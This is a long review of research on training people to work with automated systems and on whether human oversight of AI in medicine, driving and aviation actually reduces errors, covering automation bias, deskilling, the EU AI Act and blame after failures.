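*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 Penda Health clinics in Kenya. The software read clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a possible serious error. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

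Clinicians responded better to the warnings after Penda had colleagues promote the tool, tracked how each clinician responded to it, and followed up with those who were not using it well. The share of visits that ended with a red signal still showing fell from more than a third to about a fifth. Because Penda combined these measures, it is unclear whether feedback, encouragement from colleagues or the knowledge that managers were watching caused the improvement. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved their care, but they were judging their employer's project, and the study did not find a significant difference in how patients fared. The study is still unusual in measuring errors, behaviour and opinion in the same clinics.

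Hassan, Kushniruk and Borycki (2024), in *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care*, reviewed 50 articles and concluded that trust is a major driver of adoption. But adoption alone is not enough to make care safer. Asan, Bayrak and Choudhury (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Trust in Healthcare*, point out that clinicians' trust may not match patients' outcomes. The Thai nurses who discouraged patients from joining the study had sound reasons to doubt how it handled unclear images. Google's team changed the procedure after learning what happened in the clinics.

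## Training the people who work with the system

Thorough training may be one reason why the Duke nurses trusted Sepsis Watch more than the physicians did. Training can mean courses on what a system can and cannot do, rehearsals for taking over from it, or refresher practice in doing the job by hand in case the system fails.

Learning what a system can and cannot do should correct an operator's trust, whether it is too high or too low. A Ford driver who learns that BlueCruise may not brake for a stopped vehicle at motorway speeds should trust it less in that situation, while a nervous driver who learns how well it holds its lane may trust it more. Rehearsing takeovers should make them quicker and steadier, however much the driver trusts the car. Practising manual control mainly affects people's confidence in their own ability, which can change how much they rely on a machine even if their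 trust in it stays the same.

### Teaching drivers what the car can do

Most drivers never take a course in using their car's automation. For *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with owners of Level 2 cars, who said they had learned mainly by trial and error. The owners also rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff. The researchers then asked people to drive a Ford Mustang Mach-E along a 107-mile route, and left training materials in the car without telling them to use any. For some drivers, the car offered short interactive lessons at quiet points on the route, and more than 80% of this group completed most or all of them. That is encouraging, but the study did not test whether the lessons improved driving.

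In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) gave each of 60 people one of four kinds of lesson on driver-assistance features. One group watched videos, and another watched videos and answered questions along the way. The other two groups sat in a real car, where one watched a demonstration and the other drove on a closed course. Everyone then drove a simulator through nine situations that the features could not handle reliably, such as fog, a sharp bend or roadworks. The right decision was to switch the feature off.

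| Lesson | Knowledge of partial automation, before and after | Right decisions in the simulator | Trust afterwards (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video demonstration | 74%, 81% | 71% | 58 |
| Video with questions | 80%, 93% | 70% | 66 |
| Demonstration in a car | 79%, 96% | 67% | 62 |
| Practice in a car | 76%, 90% | 68% | 52 |

Knowledge rose in every group, although the rise after the video demonstration may have been due to chance. The share of right decisions barely differed between groups, but trust differed much more. People who had practised in the car had the lowest trust, but they did not make better decisions. They rated the features as more useful than did people who had only watched a demonstration in the car.

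Every driver received some training before using the simulator, so the experiment cannot show whether these lessons are better than none. Drivers still made many mistakes after the lessons. When the vehicle ahead hid a lane line, only 10 of the 60 drivers switched off lane-keeping assistance. Of the 28 collisions, 12 happened on a sharp bend, mostly because drivers relied on adaptive cruise control to slow the car. In a companion experiment with another 60 drivers, adding warnings about distraction and overtrust to some lessons did not significantly improve decisions either.

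Drivers' own experience with the system can also weaken the effect of a short lesson. In a Japanese simulator experiment, 55 people new to Level 2 heard a briefing of about five minutes, then supervised 15 minutes of smooth automated driving that ended in an emergency takeover. Some briefings explained how the system sensed the road, some stressed its limits, and some gave only basic instructions. Trust rose by about 10 to 20 points out of 100 over the session, with no significant difference between the groups. If anything, it rose most among those who had heard about the limits. Drivers whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, though the link was weak.

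Teaching people about a system's limits can also lead them to trust it too little. Earlier research cited in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these lessons made drivers, especially novices, less interested in using driver assistance. Lessons about the driver's own responsibilities led to faster takeovers than lessons about the system's limits.

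### Rehearsing the takeover

Wang and colleagues trained 48 newly licensed drivers, in three groups of 16, to use a simulated Level 3 car. The baseline group learned only how to operate it. A second group also studied crashes, the system's limits, the effects of distraction and the driver's legal responsibilities. A third group had all of this training, learned the steps of a takeover and practised four times, with feedback after each attempt. Every driver then faced four takeover requests while doing mental arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. The car gave them 6 or 10 seconds' notice of roadworks or dense fog.

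Both better-trained groups took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels about 27 metres. Rehearsal did not make takeovers any faster than study alone. It seemed to steady the steering, as drivers who had rehearsed stayed about 11 cm closer to the middle of the lane than the baseline group, but their lane position did not differ significantly from that of the group that had only studied. Trust was similar in all three groups, so the faster takeovers probably did not come from a change in trust.

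The gains may not have come entirely from skill either. Before the takeover request, the share of time spent looking at the task screen was 23 percentage points lower among drivers who had rehearsed than in the baseline group, and 15 points lower among drivers who had only studied. Both groups looked at the road more, and the rehearsal group completed fewer tasks. A driver who is already watching the road will take over sooner. Watching the road more is safer, but it takes away some of the free time that Level 3 is supposed to provide.

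Practising with an automated system does not always help people respond faster. In the four-lesson experiment by Zhang and colleagues, drivers who had practised in a car took 9.8 seconds on average to respond when adaptive cruise control reached its limits, compared with 5.6 seconds for those who had watched a demonstration in the car. The researchers suggest that a brief first attempt in an unfamiliar vehicle may have overloaded the drivers who practised. Among the older studies the researchers review, one found that simulator practice with a collision warning system led to safer behaviour and more trust than reading a manual, while another found that information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over.

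All of these experiments tested people soon after their lesson. An owner may not face a difficult takeover until months later, and the results don't show how much of the lesson they would remember by then.

### Keeping up the manual skill

After a takeover, the car's safety depends on the person driving it. *Effects of Driving Experience and Traffic Density on the Performance of Takeover* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 novices with 25 experienced drivers in a moving simulator. The experienced drivers kept closer to their lane and swerved less sharply when they took over from a Level 3 car.

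This is only indirect evidence that manual skill is worth preserving, because experienced drivers may differ from novices in other ways, and the study did not follow skilled drivers who had stopped practising. Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly, but most motorists never take another test after their first, so a driver who lets the car do nearly all the work could lose skill without anyone noticing.

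### What a driving test could check

The Dutch driving-test authority, CBR, worked with researchers in Eindhoven and Delft to study how an examiner might judge a Level 3 driver (*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026). Eight senior CBR assessors, who train driving examiners, each sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden professional driver in the front imitated an automated lane-keeping system in real traffic jams. The researchers told the assessors they did not have to watch the road while the system was on, and asked them to think aloud.

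The assessors received 88 takeover requests in total and took control another 43 times without being asked. When they received a request, they immediately checked their mirrors and looked for the reason. When they took over without a request, it was often because the car was leaving large gaps or holding up traffic. They also wanted to confirm whether they or the car was driving. Above all, they kept watching the road, and one said that "hands-off, brain-off" did not work for him.

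Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that examiners assess four things:

- whether the candidate checks all around the car before steering or braking
- whether they look for the cause of a takeover request
- whether they step in when the car is disrupting traffic
- whether they know which mode the car is in and can operate the controls

They also suggest licensing drivers in stages, so that drivers must show they can actively supervise a system before they may use one that lets them look away. They compare these drivers to pilots, who must master manual flight before they train on advanced autopilots.

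Some of this would be easy to examine, since an assessor can see within seconds whether a candidate checks the mirrors. Sustained attention is harder to test. A Dutch driving test lasts about half an hour, and anyone can stay alert for that long with an examiner in the next seat. At Level 3, the difficulty is taking over after an hour of watching films, which a short test cannot reproduce. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore think that sustained attention may belong mainly in lessons. Rewarding drivers for stepping in could also encourage the unnecessary takeovers that concerned the Minnesota researchers.

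The assessors' behaviour is a professional ideal, not a prediction of what ordinary drivers will do. One assessor attributed his constant vigilance to his job, and thinking aloud may have made all of them more careful. A language model sorted their comments into themes, but a researcher checked the quotations against the recordings, and other models produced similar themes.

Few official standards exist for the training. Wang and colleagues report that China issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems, while American and British bodies have mostly recommended training and suggested ways to deliver it.

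### Learning to catch an AI system's mistakes

Letting people experience a system's errors during training also looks more promising than warning them that errors can happen. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with the help of a program that diagnosed faults. Those who experienced the program failing during training later checked more of the evidence before accepting its advice, although the training did not completely solve the problem of insufficient checking.

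A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, found that 20 hours of AI training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed the training worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped.

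### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In each crash, false readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had persuaded the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots who flew the previous 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer course. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required it. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

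Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know about the software to deal with a fault in it, because the symptoms called for a standard procedure: switching off the electric motor that adjusts the tail. One crew did this on the Indonesian aircraft the day before it crashed, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, but the next crew did not. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

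After the first crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms and the procedure, but reading it did not let pilots experience how hard the procedure could be. The Ethiopian pilots did switch off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that replaces it. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never overpower the pilot's controls. Airlines had to install the new software, change some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft once without passengers. Every MAX pilot had to take ground lessons and a session in a full flight simulator that covered MCAS and adjusting the tail by hand.

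Passengers were slower to accept the MAX. *The New York Times* reported in December 2019 that Boeing's own research had found 40% of regular flyers unwilling to fly on it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll a year later, as US flights were about to resume, 57% of Americans said, after hearing about the plane's safety problems, that they would be unlikely to fly on it. 45% said they would still be unlikely to do so after it had been flying again for six months. Regulators had settled the new training rules by the time of the poll, so the rules had evidently not reassured everyone. But the polls did not compare people who knew about the training with people who did not, and the software was being repaired at the same time, so the case is much weaker evidence about public trust than about safety.

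### Whether the public notices training

For *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Kirchberger (2026) surveyed 524 US adults online in November 2025. Of these, 94% said a doctor's formal training in AI's limitations and errors was essential or very important to their trust in the doctor's decisions. About 85% wanted medical schools to make AI training compulsory, and 81% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI.

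They also wanted doctors to learn skills that AI cannot easily replace. Assuming that AI will one day reliably handle technical tasks such as reading scans, 70% thought medical education should focus on empathy, communication and ethical judgement, while 30% chose clinical skills such as surgery and physical examination. Many people may therefore accept a doctor with less technical skill if that doctor listens better, although a doctor who reads fewer scans may become worse at spotting the software's errors.

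The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents could call a safeguard important without having to give up accuracy, speed or money for it. They came from a commercial panel, and only 4% were under 30. About 91% described how their doctor had reacted when they brought up information from AI, which suggests either that the sample was unusually keen on AI or that some people answered carelessly.

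Patients may also assume that doctors already have this training. Nearly 80% of the respondents rated doctors' digital skills as good or very good. A 2025 survey that Kirchberger cites found that 93% of deans at US osteopathic medical schools had no policy on students' use of generative AI, and that most of the schools without a policy had no plans for compulsory training. If people take competence for granted, announcing a course will add little to their trust, but learning that there was no training could seriously damage it. The political complaints about remote robotaxi agents without US driving licences fit this pattern.

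Neither the driver-training experiments nor Kirchberger's survey tested how the public reacts to hearing about training. The rash survey could be adapted to test this by saying in only half of the visits that the clinician was trained to find AI errors. Stating the system's accuracy in every visit would help separate reassurance from a belief that trained staff make fewer mistakes.

### Training duties in the EU AI Act

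The European Union has made some training a legal duty. Its AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use them at work. In July 2026, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed the training duty and postponed other duties.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff | February 2025; in its present, softer form since 27 July 2026 |
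| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to suitably trained people | December 2027 for listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they no longer have to guarantee that each individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms in particular, and said strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation. The duty remains, and Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As* reports that regulators could enforce it from 3 August 2026.

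The duties for high-risk systems are more specific but have not yet taken effect. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, explains that the new law postponed them by 16 months for listed uses, including emergency patient triage, and by 12 months for products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires a system to let overseers understand its limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 26, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

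These requirements don't oblige anyone to train motorists, because the Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-safety laws and doesn't count a person driving privately as a deployer. For hospitals, the words "authority" and "support" may matter as much as "training", because even the well-trained nurses at Duke found it hard to press physicians for antibiotics.

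## Whether human oversight deserves the trust it attracts

The oversight duties in the EU AI Act rest on a belief that a competent person watching a high-risk system makes it safer. Many patients and passengers probably share it. The case for a human in the loop runs roughly as follows:

1. People trust an automated system more when a human checks it.
2. The human catches errors that the machine makes.
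3. The human adds few new errors.
4. The extra trust is therefore warranted.

Surveys such as the one by Bracic and colleagues are reasonable evidence that people prefer a human check. Reviewers may catch errors or add new ones, depending on what they do in practice.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose a machine errs in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of those errors and wrongly overturns a share f of the correct outputs. Then

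final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e(1 − c) counts the errors that get past the reviewer and (1 − e)f counts the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils.

A human reviewer can make an automated system less accurate by overturning correct outputs. If a machine errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors, overturning 0.5% of the correct outputs gives a final error rate of 1.49%, so review helps. Overturning 1.5% of them gives 2.47%, which is worse than having no reviewer. Review makes no difference to the error rate when f = ec / (1 − e), where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns. In this example, f is about 1.02%.

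The limit is strict because the reviewer sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. It gets stricter as the machine improves.

| Machine's error rate | Highest f at which review still helps, if the reviewer catches 50% of errors | The same, if the reviewer catches 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.13% |

A better machine also tends to get less checking, as research on complacency found, so c may fall along with e.

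The formula counts all errors equally, which is often wrong. Missing a tumour might do ten times as much harm as recalling a healthy woman. If the machine's only errors are missed tumours, in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches half of them can wrongly recall up to about 10% of the women the machine correctly cleared before review does net harm. Weighting errors by harm can also count against the human, as with the remote agent in Austin whose mistaken "No" sent a stopped car past a school bus.

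### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias lowers c in two ways. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, from omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the machine gave no prompt.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20% correctly and very experienced ones 46%.

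The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build confidence and 12 of the next 40 wrong. No hospital would knowingly keep a product that failed so often, so the experiment shows how strongly a suggestion can sway a radiologist but not how often this happens in a clinic.

A randomised trial with a real model found far less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Accuracy fell with AI in 32 observations, and only 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The paper also introduces the model, so an independent test would be useful.

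Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), asked experts whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and abandoning 38 right answers. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though it appeared to make the resulting estimates less accurate. The sample was too small for firm statistical tests.

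A reviewer can also judge the evidence correctly and still defer to the system when deciding what to do. In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists changed the patient's management to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly. An audit of their grades alone would not have detected these changes.

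Similar problems appear when doctors use language models. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues were free to ignore ChatGPT's advice, yet those given advice with planted errors got their leading diagnosis right in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others.

A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. Half saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. With errors again planted in three of six cases, this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial could not separate the effect of the signal from that of the accuracy figure. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than natural ones, which several models might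 share.

### Overruling a machine that was right

Reviewers who resist automation bias may also reject good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, provide enough detail to estimate how often each happens. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

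The published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

Treated as CORA's reviewers, the physicians corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers (c = 34%) but replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers with wrong ones (f = 10.4%). The error rate therefore rose from 12.5% for CORA alone (e) to 17.4% after review, although the physicians did much better with CORA than without it. Review would have reduced CORA's errors only if f had been below about 4.8%.

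This is a harsh test of oversight because the physicians answered first, so CORA could help only by changing their minds. In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, they had started with a wrong answer and never adopted CORA's. A reviewer who starts from the machine's output might overturn fewer correct answers, but would probably also catch fewer wrong ones. The questions also came from public test sets that may have been in the underlying language model's training data, and the physicians could not examine patients.

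CORA's citations helped physicians in some cases and misled them in others. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did. These numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may judge its sources more favorably.

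Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, yet physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it.

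*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists in an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists treated the predictions as if they were independent of their own readings, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Measured by Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, combinations of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

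Both comparisons are useful, but for different purposes. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI tool should compare doctors with the tool to doctors without it. Testing whether a human makes an AI system safer requires comparing the two together with the AI alone, and many studies that report a benefit from "human–AI collaboration" omit that comparison.

Humans and AI together did better than either alone when humans were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

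They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The formula gives lower limits on how often these people overrode the AI. To cut the error rate from 27% to 10%, the bird-watchers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. The people judging hotel reviews must have overturned at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

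This result complicates the usual case for oversight. Organisations often adopt AI because it outperforms their staff on some task, and a human check on each decision has done worst on such tasks. The check works best when the human outperforms the AI, as a specialist might when reviewing a mediocre diagnostic program.

The experiments varied widely, however, and many used students or online workers with little at stake. They measured average performance, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they reliably stop the one error in ten thousand that would kill someone. Few experiments are large enough to test whether reviewers do this.

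The finding has held up with newer technology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong.

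In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The MASAI trial shows one way to divide the work in a real service: software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. But the link between dividing the work and better results is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

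Feedback may also help reviewers improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the studies in the first review and argues that people need to learn when to rely on the AI and when to rely on themselves. Reviewers who never find out which decisions were right have little chance to learn this.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

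A reviewer's ability to catch errors could also decline with time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction (described in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

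The researchers suspect that constant exposure to such tools can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused", as Scientific American quotes them. But the study was observational, and the patients differed before and after. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, but Zhou notes that others probably remain. It is unclear whether the later patients who had an examination without AI were selected purely at random. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

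A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors after they used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
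|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group did significantly worse after they stopped. Both studies can be right, since the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations and may have become used to waiting for its prompts, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Some of the inexperienced Norwegians also did very few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary practice over two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

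Neither study tested whether doctors notice polyps that the AI fails to mark, which is the skill that matters most for oversight. Patients may gain overall even if doctors' unaided skill declines. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. The loss of skill would hurt patients mainly when the software fails or is unavailable.

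### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. It surveys 41 such policies and finds that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people cannot, the rules give a false sense of security. An agency can then defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who approves each result, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm.

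Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

The evidence on automation bias supports Green's demand for proof, but it does not show that human review always fails. The bird-watchers, for example, improved a great deal on their AI. Requiring proof may also leave an agency with a worse manual process for years while it gathers the evidence.

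To estimate c to within about 10 percentage points, an agency needs a sample of roughly 96 machine errors. If the error rate is 2%, it would have to establish the right answer in about 4,800 cases to find that many. Planting known errors among real cases would be quicker, but reviewers who know about the planted errors may become unusually watchful.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) try to specify what would make human oversight effective. They judge it by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so having a reviewer is not enough. They warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Their framework covers the reviewer's knowledge and motivation, the information the system provides, the time available and who is responsible for what.

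These conditions depend on one another. A radiologist with the authority to reject an AI result cannot use that authority well in ten seconds. Extra time does little good if the screen shows only a score and no way to check it. Incentives also matter. If a hospital counts how many scans each radiologist clears in an hour but never checks how many errors they catch, it rewards them for agreeing with the software.

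Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the person who checks each output from the people who monitor the system over time. Someone reviewing one case cannot see that a model is slowly getting worse or treats one group unfairly. In an example from *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), the humans were the problem, because judges in Virginia departed from the same risk scores in racially patterned ways. The pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many sentencing decisions together, because the judges did not have to record their reasons in a form others could assess.

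Lumbroso argues that a reviewer who can only approve or reject may understand nothing about the output. He proposes that every important decision come with a condition that would have reversed it, so that someone else can test it. For example, a diagnostic program might report that it would not have flagged sepsis if the patient's blood pressure had been normal. His supporting cases are mostly self-reported software projects, and he presents them only as illustrations.

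He also cites research in which explanations made people accept right and wrong answers alike, while sources they could check helped them tell the two apart. The physicians using CORA could check sources but still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Sources probably help only if reviewers have the time and skill to notice when one does not fit the case.

### What works and what people like

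Making people think before they accept an answer can reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", including having people make their own decision before seeing the AI's. These reduced overreliance more than explaining the AI's recommendations did. But people gave less favourable ratings to the designs that helped them most. The designs also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

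A company that chose between designs by asking its users would therefore tend to pick one that leaves more errors uncaught. The public may have the opposite preference. In the eye-clinic experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues, patients trusted a diagnosis more when the doctor had made an assessment before seeing the AI's suggestion. Requiring doctors to assess the patient first could raise public trust but annoy the doctors.

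Recent medical studies have used the same order without repeating the original experiment, and their results are more mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors consulted the AI first and others used it for a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not necessarily outperform the AI alone. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, but when their answer was right and CORA's was wrong, they abandoned it about a third of the time. Deciding first does not prevent automation bias, but it does leave a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer.

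Asking people to correct a system can also change how good they think it is. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) told participants they were reviewing the output of an AI system. The output was right 80% of the time throughout. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether the system had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse.

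In this experiment, correcting the system made no statistically significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy, although the result for accuracy came very close. The paper's summary goes further and reports that correcting the system lowered both. An earlier version of the study had found both effects, and the researchers attribute them to people remembering the errors they spent time fixing.

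In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, participants reviewed a program that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some also edited its list of the most relevant words, a partly subjective task. Editing the list made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. In both experiments people came to think the program was improving, whereas those checking photographs had come to think theirs was getting worse. The accuracy of both systems stayed at 80%. A hospital that wants to know whether its AI is improving should therefore measure the errors directly, because the impressions of the staff who check it can be wrong in either direction.

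## Blame, disclosure and trust after a failure

When a driver or reviewer misses a machine's mistake and someone gets hurt, people ask who was responsible, which can mean several things. Causal responsibility concerns whose act or omission led to the harm. Blame is a moral judgement that someone should have acted differently. Legal liability determines whom a court can punish or order to pay, and criminal and civil courts can reach different conclusions about the same crash. The duty to explain what happened can fall even on a company that did nothing wrong.

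A handover makes blame harder to assign. Suppose a car issues a takeover request and its driver grabs the wheel two seconds later, swerves and hits a cyclist. The driver swerved, but the car determined when the driver took over and in what traffic. A log that records only who had control at the moment of impact would implicate the driver. The carmaker holds the rest of the data, so a court may need the company's explanation before it can assign blame.

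### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that human operators can protect a technology by absorbing blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained out, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged filter that started the accident.

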